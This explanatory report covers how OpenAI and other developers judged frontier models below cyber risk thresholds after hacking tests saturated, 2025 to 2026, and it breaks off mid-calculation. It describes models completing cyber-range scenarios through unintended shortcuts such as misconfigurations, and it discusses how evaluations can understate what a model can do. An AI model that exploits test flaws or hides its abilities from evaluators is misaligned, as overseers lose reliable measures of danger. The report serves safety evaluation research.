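# How AI developers judged models below cyber risk thresholds after the tests were saturated, 2025 to 2026

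## Cyber tests, risk thresholds and what saturation means

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. One of these is skill at breaking into computer systems. The same skill helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, so developers treat it as a matter of degree. In published safety frameworks, they define in advance a capability threshold, the level of skill that would call for stronger safeguards. After testing, the developer formally decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and usually presents the evidence in a system card, a report released with the model.

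During 2025 and 2026, frontier models began passing most of the hacking tests that developers used to judge whether a model had reached a cyber risk threshold. Developers still placed several of the models that passed these tests below the relevant threshold. OpenAI did this repeatedly between November 2025 and July 2026, but in August 2026 it announced a model that it could no longer place below the threshold.

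### The kinds of test

The tests differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack. Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are among the least realistic. They are staged hacking exercises in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In the tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model could run commands on a Linux computer stocked with common hacking tools. The challenges included attacking web applications, taking programs apart to find weaknesses, and breaking cryptography. An in-house expert sorted them by required skill, from high school to professional level. OpenAI required every challenge above high school level to involve at least two exploitation steps in a row, so that copying a textbook example would not be enough.

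Tests on known vulnerabilities are somewhat more realistic, because the flaws once existed in real products. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark named after the standard catalogue of published flaws (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), contains 40 such cases in web applications, and OpenAI was able to run 34 of them. The model attacks a copy of the application in a sealed environment, without access to its source code. OpenAI calls its version the "zero-day" configuration, which can mislead, because a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. The flaws in CVE-Bench are public, and OpenAI only withholds their descriptions from the model.

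A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. OpenAI introduced its own with the model o3 in April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026, completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, released in April, completed it in 2 of 10.

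Errors compound over the steps of a long range, unlike in a set of separate puzzles. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It finishes the whole chain in about 19% of attempts, compared with about 72% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a large improvement on a range, and a model with excellent scores on single steps can still fail most of the time.

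In the most realistic tests, models search for new flaws in real software. In VulnLMP, OpenAI's internal version, a model works for days on widely used, well-protected programs, including web browsers. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for several developers, has built a similar benchmark, FrontierCyber, from current off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the benchmark's 197 challenges and none of the nine in the hardest group. So at least one kind of test was still far from saturated in July 2026.

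### One attempt or twelve

A score on any of these tests depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, often averaged over a few runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

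The same model can score 20% or 93%, depending on the measure. If it succeeds in 20% of attempts, the probability that it fails twelve times in a row is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%, so its pass@12 is about 93%. A model with a 5% success rate has a pass@12 of about 46%.

The example assumes that attempts are independent and tasks equally hard. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but its pass@12 is 20% too, because extra attempts don't help. Real results tend to fall between these two cases. On CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long attack scenarios from Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven at least once, but its average success rate was 28%.

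Pass@12 is the relevant measure if an attacker can fail eleven times without consequence, but pass@1 matters more if the first failure sets off an alarm. In February 2026, OpenAI used pass@12 on CTF challenges to measure peak ability and pass@1 on CVE-Bench to measure consistency. It reasoned that a consistent attacker spends less and is more likely to evade defenses that look for repeated attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for the model before it.

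### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do so in either of two ways:

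- by automating end-to-end operations against targets that are "reasonably hardened", or
- by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically.

An end-to-end operation runs from first access to final objective without a person carrying out any of the steps. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date protections and, in some definitions, active defenders.

A model is Critical if, equipped with tools and with no human intervention,

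- it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or
- it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

Each definition joins its two conditions with "or", so a model that meets either one is at that level, as OpenAI stated for Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). To place a model below the level, the company has to conclude that it meets neither. Evidence that a model cannot run a whole attack by itself is therefore not enough to place it below High, because the model may still be able to automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

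A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and tighter security inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The definitions may change. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its top levels.

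Other developers describe the level of concern differently. A table in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives their wording as of February 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold is reached when a model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", and a lower alert threshold serves as an early warning. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, but it describes the capability of concern as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, and its examples include new chains of zero-day exploits.

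These thresholds are all qualitative. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use judgment about what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, and that there is little agreement on which security practices make a target well protected. Tests produce percentage scores, so someone has to judge whether a given score means that a model has reached a threshold defined by words like "hardened" and "many".

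### How a test saturates

A test is saturated when current models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them or shows a limit. OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges became saturated more than once. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting results for the high-school and college levels and reported only the professional level.

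OpenAI then built a harder set by selecting 63 challenges, from a range of categories, that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved even with a large amount of computing power. GPT-5.3-Codex was its strongest hacking model as of February. In the system card of 9 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. Even Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, exceeded the score that OpenAI associates with the High threshold.

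Some of that rise may come from how the tasks were selected. When a tester picks tasks that one model failed, a few of those failures will have been bad luck, so the next model will do better on them even if it is no more capable. This effect can hardly explain a near-perfect score. More likely, models improved enough in five months to saturate a test designed to be hard for the previous model.

Saturation makes it harder to measure differences between models, as results on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level CTF tasks show. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% (±9.8 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (±11.6 points). The two ranges overlap, and the upper one extends past 100%. The newer model may well be much better at such tasks, but we can't tell from these results by how much. On The Last Ones, which neither model had saturated, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 7 times and GPT-5.5 succeeded twice.

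Others outside OpenAI made much the same complaint. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reported that tests "intended to be challenging for years" were saturated within months. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the firm considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though OpenAI's own results are consistent with it.

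Slater thought the tests covered only the very basics and were very far from measuring whether a model could do harm in a real environment, so he did not conclude from the results that the models were dangerous. Several developers used the same observation to justify placing their models below a threshold.

### The verdicts

OpenAI can reach one of three conclusions when it judges a model against a risk threshold. It may rule out the capability and place the model below the threshold. It may say that it "cannot rule out" the capability, because the evidence no longer supports a verdict of "below", and apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Or it may conclude that the model has the capability. OpenAI reached the second conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model was.

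| Date | Model | OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | High, below Critical |
| August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical no longer ruled out |
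| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

The July verdict repeated the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier, on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access. On 7 August, less than a month after the July card, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice about Astra, a stronger model then still in development. In it OpenAI stood by its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the notice does not contradict the July card. It does show how soon after judging one model "below Critical" OpenAI had to consider that threshold again for a stronger one.

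By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered enough further evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The GPT-6.2 models followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's determination that both are Critical too.

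The earlier rows raise the question of what supports a verdict of "below" when a model has passed the tests. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, although it did as well on the professional CTF challenges as the model that OpenAI treated as High two months later. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, although it solved nearly all of a set of challenges chosen for their difficulty and completed a 32-step network attack in more than half of its attempts.

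## What passing or failing a test can prove about capability

Developers have usually placed models below a threshold by means of an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing the harm in question. Applied to a hacking test, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass this test.
2. This model failed, even though the testers did all they could to get its best performance.
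3. Therefore, this model does not have the capability.

If any model capable of an attack could pass a test, then a model that cannot pass the test is not capable of the attack. The test does not have to be a real attack. This is useful because, as Google DeepMind acknowledged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), ethics or cost may prevent testers from running a dangerous task from end to end. They instead use safe proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

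### The premises in full

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spelled out what a developer has to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. For an inability argument, the developer has to defend six claims:

- A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, has found the strategies that a user or the model itself could follow.
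- A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, extra training meant to make it succeed.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will go on failing after release, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
- The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

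Researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledged. A model may be able to do a task by a method that the training examples don't contain. The link between a proxy task and the harm it stands for can also fail. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that success at the proxy must be necessary for the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the damage, failing the proxy is only weak evidence that the model is safe. For example, a model that is bad at breaking cryptography is still dangerous if it can get into systems another way.

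*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. It breaks down the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In its main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of CTF challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer estimates how people at different levels of skill would score. The model fails if it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The developer then reasons from that score back to the proxy task, then to the risk model and finally to the overall claim.

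Goemans and colleagues advised developers to examine the easiest harmful attacks first. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones, so a few failures provide evidence about many kinds of attack. Once a model passes the easy tasks, the developer has to argue separately about each harder kind of attack.

### What saturation removes

If a model passes, the second premise, that the model fails, is false, and the inability argument no longer applies. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the first premise is only that capable models pass, and any number of incapable models could pass too. Anyone who can run a marathon can run a mile, but so can many people who can't run a marathon.

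Luca Righetti made this point about biological weapons in August 2024, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. He described a "weird one-directionality" in the tests, because failing one suggests that a model is safe but passing doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. He expected developers to make the tests gradually harder in response. He warned that by 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions. He proposed agreeing in advance on a test so realistic that passing it would establish that a model is dangerous.

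Much of this came true for hacking. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did well on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, but the ranges had no active defenders, so the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Newer benchmarks showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but in spring 2026 some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this was partly because some of them had tested an earlier version. Scores on many of the benchmarks used in the comparison were also too close to the maximum to show the difference.

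### The same argument in probabilities

Because real tests are imperfect, the argument is better stated as a change in probability. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any testing, that a model has the dangerous capability. Suppose also that 95% of capable models and 10% of incapable models pass a discriminating test, while 99% of capable models and 95% of incapable models pass a saturated one.

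If 300 of 1,000 such models are capable, 15 of them fail the discriminating test, along with 630 of the 700 incapable models. A failure therefore cuts the probability that a model is capable from 30% to about 2% (15 of 645). On the saturated test, 297 capable models and 665 incapable ones pass, so a pass raises the probability only to about 31% (297 of 962).

| Test | Result | Probability that the model is capable (30% before the test) |
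|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | Fail | 2% |
| Discriminating | Pass | 80% |
| Saturated | Fail | 8% |
| Saturated | Pass | 31% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results in general form. It multiplies the odds that a model is capable, as estimated before the test, by the chance that a capable model gets the observed result divided by the chance that an incapable one does. For a failure on the discriminating test, this ratio is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. For a pass on the saturated test, it is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which barely changes the odds. A failure on the saturated test would still be informative, but fewer than 4% of the models in this example fail it.

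When a model passes a saturated test, the conclusion depends mostly on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose an optimist puts the chance that the model is capable at 5% and a pessimist puts it at 70%. If the model fails the discriminating test, their estimates fall to 0.3% and 11%, and both may be willing to call it safe. If it passes the saturated test, their estimates are 5% and 71%, so they disagree about as much as before.

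*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies measures that separate how probable a claim is from how much a piece of evidence has added to that probability. One measure subtracts the probability before the evidence from the probability after it. In the example, the claim that the model is *not* capable starts at 70%. A failure on the discriminating test adds nearly 28 percentage points, while a pass on the saturated test subtracts about one. Someone who started out optimistic could still be 95% confident that the model is below the threshold after the saturated test, but almost none of that confidence would come from the test.

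Making the test harder produces failures again, but they may be weaker evidence that a model is incapable. Suppose that only 40% of capable models pass a new test, along with 1% of incapable ones. A failure then lowers the probability that a model is capable from 30% to only about 21%, because most capable models fail too. Poor elicitation also weakens the evidence from a failure, because more of the capable models fail when testers don't bring out their full abilities.

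How a model passes a test may also provide information about its capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, simulated saturation by keeping only tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. The researchers then tried to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks, using only the records of their correct solutions. The best method was to have an AI judge compare the records of two models at a time. On cybersecurity tasks, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.39 for an estimate from the saturated scores alone.

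The method is promising, but judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The researchers had too little data to repeat that check for cybersecurity. A developer using the method on a new kind of model would risk underestimating its capability.

### What a run of failures shows

Testers often report that a model never succeeded at a task. How much this shows depends on the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time.

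GPT-5.6 Sol failed the nine hardest FrontierCyber challenges. If these were a random sample of similar challenges, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 28%, the 95% upper confidence limit for zero successes in nine attempts. A model with a 28% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would have about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12).

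To put the upper limit on a model's success rate below 5% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 failures in a row, and to put it below 1% they need 299. That many attempts are hard to run when each one takes days. The limit also applies only to the testers' set-up. More attempts with the same tools and budget give a better estimate of the success rate under those conditions, but they don't measure what the model could do with better tools or a larger budget.

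### When an attack needs several skills

A developer can sometimes rule out a capability from a single failure. If an attack requires several skills, a model that lacks any one of them cannot carry it out. Goemans and colleagues used this logic in their template. The attacker has to find a vulnerability and exploit it, so failing either set of challenges is enough to rule out the capability. OpenAI's cyber verdicts relied on a similar scheme with three skills.

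This arrangement offers good protection against calling a harmless model dangerous, but each saturated test removes some of it. Suppose an attack needs three skills and a model lacks exactly one, equally likely to be any of the three. A discriminating test of the missing skill detects the gap 90% of the time, and a saturated test 5%. With three discriminating tests, one for each skill, the developer correctly rules the model out in 90% of cases. This falls to 62% if one test saturates, 33% if two do, and 5% if all three do.

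Treating any single failure as proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability also raises the risk of clearing a dangerous model by accident. A capable model that passes each of three tests 95% of the time will fail at least one of them about 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% failure rate on a single test. It would be sensible to repeat a failed test before relying on the result.

The missing skill also has to be necessary for every route to the threshold, and there are two routes to each of OpenAI's thresholds.

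### Lower and upper bounds on ability

Some researchers think that no failure can rule out a capability. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task gives testers a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failed task doesn't give them an upper bound, because they have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of the model. More training, better tools or new prompting might turn the failure into a success, as when a new set of tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of vulnerabilities from 5% to 71%. A model that narrowly fails at the parts of a task might also pick up what it is missing while working on the task.

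This view has become fairly common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the worst behavior testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that if a claim about a model's capabilities leaves out how testers elicited them, it describes a testing configuration rather than the model.

Testers can sometimes rule out a capability without proving an upper bound, though a strict lower-bound view would never allow it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could barely write a coherent story, so it's safe to conclude that it can't run a cyberattack. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose looking for a margin of safety by giving the model progressively easier versions of the dangerous task until it succeeds. If a well-equipped model fails even at a much easier version, better tools would have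 to make an enormous difference for it to manage the dangerous task itself. Such a failure can be very good evidence that the model is unlikely to succeed, though it isn't proof.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that where the danger is misuse by people, such as hacking, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting a model to do harmful things. They don't have to find everything it could do. Developers have some advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training, but they would lose much of this lead if someone stole the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, especially when the attackers are states. The standard isn't enough if a model might act on its own, because the model may have abilities that no human tester has managed to bring out.

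If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task, even after testers have worked hard to draw out its best performance, that is real evidence that it can't do the real task. The view that tests show only a minimum level of capability is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is much more persuasive for a model that fails only the hardest tests, because a modest improvement in tools or computing power could be enough for it to pass those too. The UK AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

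Testers also face a trade-off between good elicitation and an informative test. When the institute estimates how long a hacking task models can complete, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time. It admits that this understates what frontier models can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that without the limit, success rates would be too high for reliable estimates. A model may therefore fail a test partly because the testers are holding it back, and such a failure does not satisfy the second premise of the inability argument.

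Clymer and colleagues gave the inability argument the highest rating for strength but rated it weak for use on very capable systems. They expected developers to move on to control arguments, which are arguments that monitoring and restrictions keep a dangerous model from doing harm. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

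### Ways the argument breaks

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, all of which can apply to hacking tests. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an outside tester getting the model to do something the developer said it couldn't. An undermining defeater is a flaw in the evidence, such as too few attempts or a broken test environment. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim doesn't follow from the test result, even if the result is accurate, such as a route to the harm that doesn't need the skill tested.

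Barrett and colleagues also drew up a checklist for cyber inability arguments. Several items on it bear directly on verdicts after saturation:

- **Confirmation bias.** A developer that wants to show inability may choose especially difficult proxy tasks. The model then fails, but a dangerous model might have failed too.
- **Anchoring.** An early assessment can have too much influence on later ones. If a saturated test leaves the probability unchanged, the previous model's "below" verdict can easily become the main reason for the next.
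- **Equivocation.** A key word may mean one thing in the conclusion and another in the evidence. "Hardened" is an obvious candidate in cyber verdicts.
- **Circularity.** Someone may have designed the test on the assumption that models lack the ability in question.
- **Overconfidence.** Similar methods may have underestimated other models, which should lower confidence in this result.
- **Unknown attackers.** A well-resourced group may have tools or data that the testers don't.

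The checklist can't remove the developer's interest in a favorable answer, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in the case. They also show that small doubts add up quickly. In a fragment with seven components that must all hold, the developer needs 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole, assuming the components are independent. A full safety case has many more parts, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a claim such as "the testers were as resourceful as real attackers". Independent lines of evidence for the same claim would help, because the case would no longer fail if one of them did.

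### "Ruled out", "not shown" and "cannot rule out"

Three phrases describe what testers may know about a dangerous capability, and the differences between them matter a great deal once tests saturate.

**Ruled out** means that there is positive evidence that the model lacks the capability, such as failure despite good elicitation on a task that any capable model could do. In the example above, this is the model with a 2% chance of being capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". In practice, developers who rule out a capability mean that the remaining probability is low enough to accept. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats claims as either true or false, although a developer's confidence comes in degrees.

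**Not shown** means only that nobody has demonstrated the capability. The term applies equally to a model that failed a hundred good tests and one that nobody has tested.

OpenAI concluded that it **cannot rule out** the capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, which doesn't mean that the model probably has it. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. Under another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer runs deeper tests if preliminary ones can't rule out a hazardous capability.

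If a model has passed a saturated test and done nothing more dangerous, it has a 31% chance of being capable, so its dangerous ability has not been shown but its developer cannot rule it out. Which of these decides the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a safety case, reviewers assume a system is unsafe until someone convincingly argues otherwise. By that standard, "not shown" isn't enough to place a model below a threshold, and a developer whose model has passed the tests needs other evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability.

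## OpenAI's rule that passing was necessary but not sufficient

In November 2025, OpenAI placed its new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below the High threshold. The model had scored 76% on the company's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explained that passing OpenAI's tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be rated High. OpenAI applied the same rule in December to GPT-5.2-Codex, which it also placed below High, and in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High.

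### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits that are useful in a real operation, automating an attack end to end, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It then matched each skill with a test.

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it |
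|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional-level CTF challenges | Share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts |
| Automating an attack end to end | Cyber range | Share of scenarios completed at least once in 16 attempts |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench (known flaws in web applications) | Average success rate in a single attempt |

OpenAI concluded that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High. Falling short on any one test is therefore enough to rule a model out, which is an inability argument. OpenAI reasoned that a model could excel on all three and still fall below High because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, its range had no defenses that might interrupt the model.

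High may not require all three skills. OpenAI's definition lets a model reach High by either of two routes, but the three-skill scheme effectively requires both. OpenAI justified this by pointing to the past incidents, which it did not list. But people carried out those attacks, usually in teams, and a team that needed all three skills could divide them among its members and tools. A criminal group that already runs operations well may lack only a supply of new exploits, and a model that provided them would remove its bottleneck.

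In OpenAI's defense, most would-be attackers are not in that position. If they lack all three skills, a model that supplies only one leaves two bottlenecks. The scheme therefore works fairly well for assessing the risk from attackers with little experience, but much less well for states and established criminal groups.

The choice of CVE-Bench has a similar problem. OpenAI acknowledged that flaws in web applications matter less in real operations than flaws in operating systems, and gave this as a reason why a good score is not sufficient. For the same reason, a good score is not necessary for a model to be High, since a model that is excellent at attacking operating systems but mediocre at attacking web applications might well be High and still fail the test.

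### Two verdicts below High

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80% on CVE-Bench. On the cyber range, it passed six of eight scenarios, including several that earlier models had failed, got partial credit for a seventh, and failed only the most sophisticated one. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, a feature that lets a model keep working on a task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows in these tests.

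OpenAI's main stated reason for placing the model below High was that its results on CVE-Bench were inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High. The model's CTF score also missed its threshold, and Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw no sign that it met either condition for High.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) agreed that the model was below High, but it made several other recommendations to OpenAI's leadership:

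- make the cyber tests harder,
- invest in cybersecurity safeguards more quickly,
- keep checking that outside testers are getting the best performance out of the models, and
- look into ways of assessing cyber harm beyond the two routes in the framework.

Someone can ask for harder tests and still trust the current verdict, since a test may be good enough for one model and too easy for the next. The last recommendation raises a more basic doubt, because if a model can cause severe harm in other ways, it could be dangerous without meeting the definition of High.

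On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason was models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". The consistency requirement rests on the same intuition, that an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect.

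Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and placed it below High too. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the model was OpenAI's strongest so far on the professional CTF challenges, and its CVE-Bench score had risen to 87%. It passed 8 of 11 scenarios on the cyber range, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI again cited a lack of consistency and repeated its sentence about occasional mistakes, but this time it did not describe the CTF score as falling short.

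### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three tests. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench and matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the CTF challenges. It also passed 80% of the range scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex on the same enlarged set.

The company called these canary thresholds, meaning test scores, set in advance, at which the developer can no longer rule out the capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already included such scores under the name "indicative thresholds". Under the framework, reaching one is a sign that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below them, SAG may conclude that it lacks the capability. If it scores above them, SAG might recommend safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", a more thorough investigation that may include attacks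 staged by human experts. SAG also considers other evidence, so the scores alone don't decide the matter.

GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's canary thresholds, and OpenAI said it was "treating" the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted that qualification when he announced on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Irregular's *Model Evaluation* is more cautious, describing High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger.

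Because of this precaution, OpenAI monitored conversations for signs of serious hacking, sent some risky requests to a less capable model and required people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. In March it extended High-level cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

### Comparing range scores between cards

The range percentages in different system cards are not comparable, because OpenAI kept adding scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed the same nine scenarios in the December and February cards, but its pass rate fell from 82% to 60% because OpenAI had added four scenarios, all of which the model failed. Someone who compared the headline figures might conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex, with 80% in February, was slightly worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been in December.

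| Model | The 11 scenarios used in December | All 15 scenarios used in February |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |

OpenAI also changed how it scored solutions that its test designers had not intended. In November, it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partial credit for completing one scenario through an accidental misconfiguration. In December, it recorded that result as a failure but gave GPT-5.2-Codex a full pass for another unintended solution to the same scenario. If both had counted as passes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed ten scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex eight.

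By February, OpenAI had repaired the scenario, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. GPT-5.3-Codex also found unintended solutions to two other scenarios. After OpenAI fixed the flaws, the model passed one and failed the other.

A shortcut defeats the purpose of a scenario meant to test a particular skill. But an attacker would use a shortcut, and real networks have plenty of accidental misconfigurations. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in November that an unintended solution is no less worrying than the intended one and that the model should get credit for it. He seems to be right when the question is whether a model is dangerous, and in February OpenAI itself described the two shortcuts as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". It would be best to report results both with and without credit for shortcuts.

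### Did consistency really improve?

OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, which OpenAI tested with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a very small difference on which to base different verdicts.

OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 runs. A score of 87% is about 89 successful runs, and 90% is about 92, so the two models differ by three runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of a score near 88% is

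√(0.88 × 0.12 / 102) ≈ 0.032,

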